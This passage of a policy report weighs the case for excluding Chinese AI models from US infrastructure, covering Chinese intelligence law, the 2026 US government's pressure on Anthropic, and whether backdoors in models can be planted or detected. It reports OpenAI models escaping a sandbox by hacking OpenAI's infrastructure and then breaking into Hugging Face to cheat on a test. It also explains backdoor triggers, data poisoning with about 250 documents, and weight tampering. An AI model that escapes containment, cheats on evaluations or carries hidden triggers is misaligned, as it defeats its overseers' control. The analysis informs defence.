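Remler wants standards that apply to any model, "large or small, open-weight or closed, American or foreign". He adds that no existing Chinese model would come close to passing. If he is right, a common standard would now exclude much the same Chinese models as an origin rule. But a common standard would also exclude bad American models, and a developer whose model failed could qualify by fixing it.

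These proposals do take some account of origin. Remler would measure, among other things, a model's ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, a test that an American developer's model is unlikely to fail. Fedasiuk would forbid federal contractors to use models that process data on servers in adversary countries, but this rule concerns the server's location and would not apply to a self-hosted Qwen model. Amodei would test all capable models alike but wants tighter controls on chip sales to China.

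A common standard is weakest against deliberate sabotage. Fedasiuk concedes that a certified model, even one of moderate size, could still contain a backdoor, and he hopes to make poisoning difficult enough to "deter casual threat actors". A government that wanted to damage a rival's water supply would not be a casual actor, and it would probably build a model that passed every published test. Such a standard is therefore much better suited to weaknesses that testers can measure, such as obedience to instructions hidden in an email, than to the danger OpenAI described.

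Supporters of exclusion can point to a precedent for judging the supplier instead of the product. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the antivirus software of Kaspersky, a Russian company. As Remler recounts, the department reasoned that Russian law compelled Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services and that the software had privileged access to customers' systems, so the risk was unacceptable however well the product worked. Remler would consider using the same legal power against particular Chinese developers with ties to the security services. The comparison fits a hosted Chinese service, whose developer keeps a live connection to the customer, better than it fits a downloaded model.

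The common standard doesn't exist yet. NIST can write guidelines but cannot make them binding. Remler estimates that CAISI would need about $60 million a year to test models regularly. Microsoft is the only large cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, and its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate such models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Remler describes as the most capable government body of its kind, published evaluations only of American systems until 2026. An operator told to judge a model by testing it may therefore find that nobody else has tested it.

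### Can Washington do the same?

If a government's power over a developer is a reason to avoid the developer's models, that reason may apply to American models too. Critics of an origin rule can cite two episodes in 2026 in which the US government pressured Anthropic.

The earlier dispute was over the terms of the Pentagon's use of Claude. Anthropic refused to let it use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company accept all lawful uses and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused. The act lets the government direct private industry for national defence. According to Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026), which cites Axios, the aim of invoking it was to make Anthropic "tailor its model to the military's needs". This is uncomfortably close to what OpenAI feared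 from Beijing, although Hegseth openly sought a more obedient model for his own forces.

It is unclear whether he had the power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, finds that it depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities help both sides. Lawfare reports that after Anthropic refused, the administration apparently dropped the threat, and that it then moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

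The June episode affected many more people. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the models it had released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

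Europeans concluded from the order that relying on American models is also risky. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy found it striking that one foreign government could "shut down a model overnight for all non-US citizens", and Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said that American models can be "shut off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons", The Decoder reports. The European AI Forum complained that Europeans had no warning, no right of appeal and no veto. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. The council also saw a resemblance between Washington's assertion of control over AI companies and the Chinese approach.

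China's own security establishment has warned about American models. On 13 September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in the journal of China's internet regulator that named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He wrote that they make finding software flaws and developing malware much more efficient, creating serious risk for China's critical information infrastructure. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) notes that Chen gave no example of an attack.

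Chen was worried about outsiders using American models to attack Chinese systems. His warning is closer to the House chairmen's complaint that hackers can use Zhipu's model than to OpenAI's concern about American operators that build on a Chinese model. A Chinese power company could avoid every American product and still face the danger he described.

### Courts, press and alliances

Supporters of exclusion reply that the American and Chinese governments are not alike. An American company can sue its government, journalists can expose an abusive order, and many of the countries that depend on American AI are US allies. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) says the Chinese Communist Party, by contrast, "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The events of 2026 partly test this reply.

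Anthropic challenged two supply-chain risk designations, each made under a different law. On 27 August a judge in California set one aside as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, record). Anthropic had defied the defence secretary in public, stayed in business and won one of its two cases, which is substantial evidence for the reply.

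Anthropic's loss in the D.C. Circuit shows how far judges may defer to a claim of national security. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges also allowed the Pentagon to exclude the company before hearing its objections. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

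The majority's reasoning is also relevant to operator control. Anthropic had argued that it lacked a back door or remote "kill switch" for the Pentagon's copy of Claude. The judges answered that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A waterworks using a downloaded Chinese model also has to choose between keeping an ageing model and installing a new one from the same developer, though it might tolerate an old model for longer than an army would.

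The government lifted the June shutdown order on 30 June after talks with Anthropic, not because of a court ruling. Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique that caused the alarm, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) it also promised the government earlier access to future models. Government pressure therefore led an American developer to change a product's safeguards within three weeks. But Anthropic announced the change, which was meant to make misuse harder.

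**Press.** The government did not publish the June order, so the public learned of it from Anthropic, which announced it the same day. Within three days, about 100 cybersecurity leaders had signed a letter of protest. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company running such a campaign against a security order. However, a secret order to alter a model would be much easier to hide than a shutdown, which customers would notice. Reporters would need somebody to leak it, which a free press makes more likely but doesn't guarantee.

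Alliances gave no protection in June, when French and German users lost access along with everyone else. They may protect better against sabotage, since a government has little reason to damage the power grid of a country whose help it wants.

The reply is therefore fairly strong against the fear of secret tampering but weak against the fear of losing access. Its importance also depends on the buyer. An American waterworks is already subject to American law, so choosing a model from a rival power gives it little protection from its own government. A utility in India or Brazil has to choose between two foreign governments, so it has reason to take the comparison seriously. Its safest choice might be downloaded weights from either country, because no government could have switched those off on 12 June.

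The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes that the objection to AI in "the wrong state's hands" may be correct as US policy "but it is not a safety argument". This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents an origin rule as a technical finding. It is weaker against an origin rule meant to protect American infrastructure, because the risk there depends partly on who the likely enemy is.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

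American AI models carried out the intrusion that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off their safeguards to get a clearer measurement. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model, and a stronger unreleased one. According to Uren, the models hacked OpenAI's infrastructure to escape from the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. They then broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

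Nobody had ordered the attack, and the models came from OpenAI, a leading American company that kept their weights private. An operator therefore cannot assume that an American agent will stay within its limits. The incident also weakens a simple version of the argument for local control, that a closed network makes any model safe, because the models got out of a sandbox that OpenAI had built itself.

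The break-in doesn't show that Chinese models behave better. The public knows about it partly because OpenAI disclosed it, and Remler complains that Chinese developers evaluate their models less rigorously than American developers do and don't publish comparable documentation. That may be the only reason there are no similar reports from China. Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of the same kind of hacking before long. The incident also has little bearing on state compulsion, since an accident in an American laboratory doesn't make a deliberate Chinese backdoor less likely.

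The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had given its models a hacking task with the safeguards off. A utility would do neither with an agent that writes work orders, but it would still have to decide what the agent can access. Avijit Ghosh, who works on AI policy at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including the agent's permissions and the sandbox it runs in.

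### Where the positions part

The fear of sabotage is a reason to exclude Chinese suppliers only if the Chinese state could make a developer alter a model and would want to. Even then, a common standard for all suppliers could replace an origin rule, but only if its tests had a reasonable chance of finding a backdoor that the developer had tried to hide.

The two sides also interpret the existing test results differently. Weak safeguards in released Chinese models might be a reason to distrust Chinese developers in general, or just faults that a standard should catch in any developer's product. Supporters of local control have to show that self-hosting does more than remove the risk to data, and in particular that it limits the damage from a model that was already unsafe when the operator downloaded it.

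Supporters of exclusion rely on the experience with Huawei, but that comparison holds only if model weights share the features that made Huawei's telecoms equipment a concern. Even if it does, supporters still have to answer Fedasiuk's objection that a ban would be impossible to enforce and would seriously harm American developers.

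## Could the Chinese state compel a developer to alter a model, and would it?

Lawyers and officials were debating state compulsion in China long before AI models became a concern, but they mostly asked whether Huawei would have to help Chinese spies. That debate answers only part of the question, because an order to sabotage a model would require the developer to damage its customers' property, which goes further than helping spies collect information.

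### The National Intelligence Law

American officials most often cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which took effect on 28 June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts" in accordance with the law. The translation is from the Federal Communications Commission's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020). Article 7 also requires them to keep secret what they know of intelligence work, so a developer that received a request could not lawfully warn its customers.

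Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies call in this help, but translations differ on how forcefully. The agencies "may demand" it in the version that The Diplomat (2019) quotes, and "may require" it in a machine translation of the official text. The Federal Communications Commission used the milder "request" in its paraphrase, even though it was arguing that the law is coercive. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean any of the three. The penalties in Article 28 give a better idea of the pressure. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

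Huawei's defenders cite Article 8 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the "legitimate rights and interests" of individuals and organisations. Other articles forbid agents to exceed their powers and let anyone report or sue them for doing so. Article 25 provides for compensation to organisations that lose property by helping intelligence agencies. A developer that lost its foreign customers over a backdoor might try to claim it, although the article leaves the details to other regulations.

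None of these articles mentions sabotage. Article 11 gives the agencies the task of collecting and handling information about foreign-linked activity that endangers China's security. A request for a customer's chat logs might fit that description, but an order to make a model shut down pumps in Ohio fits it badly, because stopping a pump gathers no information. However, Article 2 lists protecting sovereignty and territorial integrity among the purposes of intelligence work, and Article 10 lets the agencies use the necessary "methods, means and channels" at home and abroad. An official who wanted a legal basis for sabotage during a conflict over Taiwan could probably build one from those two articles.

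Scholars disagree about how much the law changed. Weeks after it passed, Tanner (2017) called its obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* and argued that Beijing had moved from defence to offence. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University has replied that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying, and that intelligence work under the law must be defensive. Mike Pence, then the American vice-president, told an audience in Munich that the law gives Beijing access to any data that touches Huawei's equipment. Edward Lehman, a lawyer quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in *U.S. shall stop accusing China's National Intelligence Law*, said that Pence had "completely misread this law".

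Jeremy Daum, who founded the website China Law Translate, has made a more careful case for a narrow reading. In 2024 he wrote that it is far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make people actively help gather information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the penalties apply only to obstruction. But Daum also thinks a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever Article 7 means.

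Much of the argument over Huawei was about whether Chinese law reaches a company's operations abroad, which matters less for AI. Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a Swedish law firm's report, concludes that the law could reach the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups through their parent companies and their Chinese staff. The Federal Communications Commission relied heavily on this report, although the firm had expressly not addressed what the law requires anyone to do. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's National Knowledge Centre on China, agrees about subsidiaries. She adds that a draft of the law listed enterprises, parties and armed forces separately, while the final text says only "organisations", apparently to leave nobody out. The law's reach abroad matters for a phone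 network because a supplier's local staff may install and maintain the equipment. But a developer in Hangzhou could alter a model's weights in its own office before release, where Chinese law applies on any reading.

### Cybersecurity, data and software flaws

The Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016, is more specific about technical help. It requires network operators to give technical support to police and state-security bodies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. However, the law applies to networks inside China, as Mannheimer Swartling point out, and it forbids suppliers from putting malicious programs in their products.

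An amended version of China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress, in *China* (2026), lists state support for AI, higher fines and a wider reach abroad among the changes. According to the introduction to a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the new language on AI concerns using it to improve cybersecurity and making AI programs more secure. The wider reach doesn't require Chinese companies to act against anyone abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, explains that Article 77 used to cover foreigners who endangered China's critical information infrastructure and now covers any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. Article 3 places cybersecurity work under "the leadership of the Communist Party of China", in a machine translation on the website of NIAID,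 a US medical research institute. A court would struggle to derive a specific duty from that phrase, but officials hardly need one if the Party has the final say.

The Data Security Law of 2021 likewise obliges organisations to cooperate when police or state-security bodies need data for national security or criminal investigations. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government agency, warned that China's recent security laws give Beijing "expanded legal grounds for accessing and controlling data" that American firms hold in China. Anyone who uses a service hosted there is seriously exposed. Neither the Data Security Law nor the Cybersecurity Law expressly provides for secretly changing how a model behaves.

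China's rules on software vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, may give the state a way to exploit a product without ordering anyone to tamper with it. A company that learns of a security flaw in its own network product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules also forbid people to pass undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations, except the product's maker. Officials can therefore learn of a flaw before most users have a chance to fix it.

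In 2021, an Alibaba cloud-security engineer found Log4Shell, an extremely serious flaw in a logging tool used by companies worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the division had not promptly told the ministry as well.

Suppose a developer discovered that a certain string of characters makes agents built on its model obey a stranger. If the rules applied, the developer would have to report the weakness to the ministry within two days. An intelligence service that obtained the report could use the weakness against a foreign utility, and some downloaded copies of the model might never be fixed. It is unclear whether the rules cover a model's behaviour, since their drafters had ordinary hardware and software in mind.

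### The Zhong Lun opinion

The best-known legal argument that a Chinese company need not plant backdoors is one that Huawei commissioned from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. Huawei submitted the 37-page opinion to American regulators in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, an article for the Financial Times, sets four of its claims against the views of other lawyers:

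- No law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor, so Huawei has no duty to install one.
- Chinese law protects the legitimate interests of businesses.
- Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad are outside the territorial jurisdiction of the National Intelligence Law.
- The state can demand help with counter-terrorism and counter-espionage only for clear and specific purposes.

The claim about backdoors is the most relevant to AI, and it is a fair reading of the text. Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, still called it "disingenuous" because it leaves out the larger question of how far the duty to cooperate extends, and the laws don't define cooperation. Zhong Lun answered that the intelligence law does not compel "malicious activities", and that these would breach the constitutional principle of privacy. The privacy argument would help an AI developer less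 than it helped Huawei, because an altered model could stop a pump without invading anyone's privacy.

Huawei also told the British parliament that Clifford Chance, a London law firm, had reviewed the opinion. Clifford Chance thought that the opinion "provides a sound analysis", but said the firm was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, from the Czech-based China project Sinopsis, reports that the review carries a warning not to treat it as a legal opinion. Sinopsis also objects that Zhong Lun's managing partner is a deputy Party secretary. That is a reason to doubt the firm's independence, but it does not change the wording of the statutes.

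Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, raised a different objection to the opinion, arguing that Zhong Lun and Clifford Chance had assumed Chinese courts would hold the state to the letter of the law. "They are an arm of the state," he said of the courts in an email to Reynolds, quoted in *US Legal Expert*. He also thought the argument about subsidiaries left out the obvious route, in which the authorities instruct the Chinese parent and the parent instructs its subsidiary.

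In November 2019 Huawei submitted a commissioned reply that called Clarke's interpretation "misguided, and unsupported by evidence". The reply cited China's Administrative Procedure Law, which lets companies sue the government, and a public directory with millions of cases in which firms had sought relief from official decisions. Those cases show that Chinese companies do take officials to court, but Huawei needed a case in which a company had refused to help the intelligence services and won. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that there was "no such case in China", and Zhong Lun's spokesperson said that the lack of published precedent was normal because such cases were rare.

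Not all foreign experts side with Clarke. He acknowledged, in a post reproduced on the blog page *Huawei*, that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania Law School had submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei. But Clarke's argument is hard to rebut by citing the statutes, because it isn't about their content. According to the Federal Communications Commission, one of Huawei's own experts conceded that his view was purely legal and did not take political realities into account.

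### Courts, Party committees and licences

In Carlsson's view, the intelligence law confirms existing practice. She writes that Chinese citizens and companies find it hard to refuse the authorities because of basic power relations and custom rather than any statute. On this view, repealing Article 7 of the law would change little for DeepSeek.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023), similarly found that the Party uses law across the legal system "as a tool to wield power, not constrain it". The Party appoints, promotes and dismisses judges, and local governments control the courts' budgets. Zhou Qiang, as chief justice, told Chinese courts to resist Western ideas of judicial independence. A company that relied on those courts against the Ministry of State Security would be taking a serious risk.

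The same ministry might not have to approach the company's leaders. The Federal Communications Commission repeats a 2012 congressional warning that Chinese intelligence services need only recruit working-level technicians or managers. At an AI developer, one engineer with access to the training data might be able to add a few hundred poisoned documents without telling the chief executive. Even a sincere promise by the developer to refuse any order would not prevent this.

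Observers disagree about how much control the Party has through its committees inside companies. American officials see the committees as a way to pressure companies. Hawes (2022), a legal scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, thinks companies largely use them for their own purposes. He cites a 2010 survey in which almost 70% of private entrepreneurs who belonged to the Party were the Party secretaries of their own firms. Party branches in most private companies met only once every three to six months, and 15% of firms held no regular meetings. By his count, the number of private firms with Party committees fell by about 400,000, or 21%, between 2017 and 2019.

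These figures are good evidence that a committee does not run the average Chinese company day to day. But they are fairly old and cover millions of ordinary businesses, and a developer of strategic technology may attract much closer supervision. CNAS's *We Can't Tell if Chinese Firms Work for the Party* (2019) questioned the assumption, then spreading in Washington, that the Party controls every Chinese company. In 2026, CNAS published Remler's much firmer judgement that Chinese companies have no legal or political room to refuse a request from the Party.

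Hawes disagrees about refusal too. He writes that private and state-owned companies regularly resist Party policies and orders that would hurt their business, partly because the Party and the security services are full of corruption and factional fights. But Yang found no public example of a company refusing Beijing's requests for data, other than by leaving China. Both may be right. A company can neglect an anti-corruption campaign or an environmental target for years, but a direct demand from state security is harder to refuse, and a company that quietly resisted one would not publicize it.

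State shareholdings give officials a more formal channel of influence. The House chairmen found that state investors back some of the AI developers, and even a tiny stake can carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of the three seats on its board. State-linked investors later took a similar "golden share" in an Alibaba subsidiary. A director appointed this way can raise questions about content or strategy, but a board is poorly suited to arranging sabotage because every additional person who knew about it could leak it.

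Officials have a more routine source of leverage in their power to approve products. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, keeps a register of public AI products, and CNAS describes a broad security assessment that developers must pass before launching one. If a developer annoyed the regulator, the regulator could delay approval of its next product. Beijing also decides who gets state computing subsidies. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop companies from publishing model weights, "whether through legal or other means".

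But blocking a model's release is much easier than corrupting the model. An official can block a release with a phone call, and the developer's engineers have nothing to hide afterwards. To corrupt a model, officials would need skilled people to design a backdoor, insert it without damaging the product, and keep it secret for years.

### Censorship as a precedent

Chinese regulators already make developers change how models behave. The 2023 measures on generative AI require services to "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that "subverts state power". According to CNAS, these measures and the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms also give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Technical standards turn the general duties into tests that developers have to pass.

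The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not oblige a developer to censor a model that it publishes for foreigners. But Webster writes that models have a degree of political discipline "built into the weights themselves", so the published model still contains some of the censorship. A developer would have to do extra work to make an uncensored version for export, and it might worry about how officials would react.

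Censorship is therefore a documented case of the state shaping models that foreign companies use, however often tests find their answers slanted. It gives OpenAI's warning some support, because developers have complied with a demand that makes their product worse for some users. They have also learned to make a model respond differently to selected subjects, which loosely resembles a trigger.

Chinese developers' compliance with censorship rules does not prove that they would sabotage a model on command. A developer that censors gains access to the Chinese market and loses little abroad, where business users rarely ask about censored topics. Hundreds of employees can work on compliance because the rules are public, and a regulator can check the result with a list of questions. Sabotage would offer the developer no comparable reward and could ruin its foreign business. Its engineers would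 also have to keep the secret, even after some had joined a competitor or emigrated. The Party has an obvious domestic reason to control political speech in China, but no such reason to damage a water utility in peacetime.

As of August 2026, no one had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, let alone one ordered by Beijing. An order could have stayed secret, though, whether the developer carried it out or its managers talked officials out of it.

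### Chinese hackers in infrastructure networks

US agencies have evidence that China prepares to sabotage infrastructure by means other than altering AI models. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and several allied agencies warned about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state. The group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. The agencies judged that its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, and that it was preparing to move from office networks into the systems that control physical equipment so that it could disrupt them in a major crisis or war with the United States. China denies involvement.

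Salt Typhoon, another group that American agencies link to China, appears to have a different purpose. In August 2025 CISA and its partners described a "deliberate and sustained campaign" by this and overlapping groups to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure networks around the world. The hackers exploited flaws in routers and stayed in telecoms, transport, lodging and military networks, creating what the agencies described as a global espionage system. Someone who controls a phone company's routers could presumably also switch them off, but the announcement does not accuse the group of planning to.

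Volt Typhoon is thus the better evidence on motive. If the agencies are right, Beijing wants to be able to cut off American water and power in a war, and has accepted a considerable risk of being caught preparing to do so. That makes the fear of a sabotaged model much harder to dismiss.

But Volt Typhoon also gives Beijing an alternative to altering a model. The group mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on its victims' machines. It hid its traffic behind hijacked routers in homes and small offices, many of them old models from the American companies Cisco and Netgear. It needed no Chinese supplier, and no Chinese technology company lost its customers when the Americans exposed it. A backdoor in Qwen would have to add enough to this approach to justify the risk to Alibaba.

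### What a backdoor would cost Beijing

China currently gains a good deal from open models. Webster says they put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also put pressure on American developers' high prices. One proven backdoor would endanger these benefits, probably for every Chinese developer.

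The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, argues that Article 7 led other countries to scrutinise Chinese citizens and companies generally. If the law alone had that effect, the discovery of a working backdoor would have a far greater one. Many Western governments already distrust Chinese suppliers and could hardly distrust them much more, but companies in those countries are still downloading the models, so China still has plenty to lose.

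A backdoor is also hard to keep secret in published weights. A hacker can delete logs before leaving a network, but once a developer releases a model, thousands of strangers have permanent copies that they can test with any detection method invented over the next decade. Chinese companies and parts of the Chinese army use the same families of models, so if American intelligence found the trigger, it might be able to use the backdoor against them. Chinese officials could try to give domestic users a clean version, but anyone who obtained both files could compare them.

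Supporters of exclusion argue that Beijing would save the option for a war, which answers some of these objections well. In a war, China would expect sanctions and the loss of its American customers anyway, so the commercial cost would hardly matter. The agencies interpret Volt Typhoon the same way. The group had access for years and, as far as the public knows, did not use it to destroy anything.

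Downloaded models are difficult to backdoor for wartime use because the developer has to insert the backdoor before release, without knowing when or whether a war will come. Operators replace their models as better ones appear, so the developer would have to do this in one release after another. If outsiders had a 5% chance of discovering the backdoor in any one release, their chance of discovering at least one over ten releases would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The 5% is invented, and a very well-hidden backdoor might be much harder to find, but the risk of discovery accumulates with each release while the benefit remains hypothetical.

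The operator of a service hosted in China avoids this problem because it could offer an unaltered model for years and replace it on the first day of a war, leaving nothing to discover beforehand. A Chinese developer could do the same, with a short delay, to a utility that automatically installs all its updates. The argument about saving the option for a war therefore applies much more strongly to these arrangements than to a file that a utility downloaded and tested two years earlier.

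Beijing could also limit the consequences of discovery by asking for a change that looks like a mistake. A model that writes slightly insecure code, or that too readily obeys instructions hidden in an email, would be useful to Chinese hackers, and its developer could apologise for the fault and publish a correction. Such a request seems more plausible than one for a secret phrase that makes the model stop the pumps. It would also be almost impossible to prove, because developers introduce the same faults through carelessness.

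## Could harmful behaviour be hidden in a model, and would a buyer find it?

Researchers regularly plant hidden behaviour in small models to study it, so hiding behaviour in a model is clearly possible. It is much harder to say whether a buyer would notice. This matters because an alteration ordered by Beijing would not harm a foreign utility whose engineers noticed it and discarded the model.

### Why engineers cannot read the weights

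A reviewer can't find harmful behaviour in a model by reading its weights the way they would read source code. If a contractor slipped a line into an ordinary program that stopped a utility's pumps whenever a weather bulletin contained a certain phrase, a careful reviewer could find the line, see what it does and delete it. A model instead turns text into numbers and combines them with billions of weights to produce a score for every possible next word. Training spreads what the model learns across these weights, and a single weight may play a part in spelling, arithmetic and French. A reviewer would learn nothing about the model's behaviour by looking at the weights one at a time, and at one a second would need about 400 years to get through a model with 13 billion of them.

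Engineers judge a model mostly by running it and looking at the answers. This works fairly well for ordinary flaws. A model that misreads handwritten dates will misread them about as often in testing as in use, provided the tests include enough of them. But whoever plants a backdoor chooses a trigger that other people are unlikely to come across, so a backdoored model can get the same test scores as a clean one.

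*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists research attacks triggered by a writing style or a sentence structure rather than a strange word. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that turns harmful when its instructions mention a particular year, so a utility's agent could in principle behave well until 2028. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have also made further training the trigger, and many companies train a model further as soon as they download it.

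A model's behaviour alone often won't show whether a fault is a backdoor. CrowdStrike, a security company, found a link between political topics and insecure code in a DeepSeek model, but training could have produced that link by accident. Proof of intent would probably have to come from other evidence, such as the training data or an employee who talked.

### Who could plant a backdoor

A model's developer can hide harmful behaviour in it far more easily than anyone else can, because the developer chooses all the training data and decides what the model learns last. Before release, it can also check that the trigger works and test whether published detection tools find anything. A government that compelled a developer would gain all these advantages, and a disloyal engineer at the company would have some of them.

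An outsider can only attempt data poisoning, which means putting documents where a developer might collect them, such as the public web, and hoping they end up in the training data. According to Anthropic, getting material into the data has always been the main difficulty for outsiders. The backdoor must then survive the developer's later training, which the outsider cannot see, and any defences the developer has added.

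Someone could also tamper with a model after its release. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a November 2026 demonstration in which Microsoft researchers gave an AI agent a backdoor by changing a handful of its neurons, the small units that the weights connect. An attacker could do this to a downloaded copy and upload it again under a familiar name. An operator can guard against altered copies fairly easily by checking that the file's digital fingerprint matches the one the developer published. A match shows that the file is the developer's own, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that the developer put there.

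### The poisoning study

The best evidence on what an outsider could do comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, say 0.1%. For a large model, even a tiny share would mean an enormous number of documents. The study tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, regardless of the size of the training data.

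The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard training sets ranged from about 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular keyword. They gave the finished models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the keyword, and measured how garbled the continuations were.

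With 250 poisoned documents, the team planted the backdoor in all four sizes of model, but 100 were not enough to do so reliably in any of them. The attack worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models, even though the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest's. The team also poisoned the later stage of training, in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. There they planted a more worrying backdoor in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean data a hundredfold.

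Gibberish is a nuisance that a utility would notice at once. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during training without teaching the model a further task. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion weights, or for complicated behaviour such as writing code with hidden flaws, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. A backdoor that made an agent run the pumps normally for two years and then stop them would be more complicated still. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors they planted at the start of training would survive the safety training that real models go through afterwards.

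The finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model has little bearing on the risk of state compulsion, although people who warn against Chinese models sometimes cite it. A developer acting on orders could use as many documents as it wanted. The small number matters more for a lone engineer who wants to avoid attention, and for outsiders, who can attack any company that trains on the public web. If poisoning takes so few documents, Chinese agents might try it on an American model without involving DeepSeek.

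### What 3,000 clean tests show

Most buyers would start by testing the model on the kind of work they want it to do. Suppose the water utility gives its agent 3,000 maintenance emails, chosen at random from those it normally receives, and the agent handles every one correctly. If the agent's true failure rate on such emails is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The utility can ask how high *p* could be before a perfect result became implausible, say less than 5% likely:

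(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 tests, *p* is about 0.1%, so the utility can be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than one in a thousand such emails.

This limit is useful to know for ordinary flaws, but an agent that handles 1,000 emails a day could still make a mistake every day. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the utility would need about 300,000 clean tests.

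The result is almost useless for ruling out a backdoor, because the calculation covers only emails like those in the test. If none of the 3,000 emails contained the trigger, a backdoored agent would have passed just as a clean one would, so the result should not make the utility any more confident that the agent has no backdoor. The trigger's rarity in ordinary mail doesn't help, because the attacker decides when to send it and might need it only once.

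Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If the trigger is a sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possible sequences. A machine that had tried a million every second since the Big Bang would have tested less than half of them. The trigger might also be something other than a sequence of words, such as a date or a writing style.

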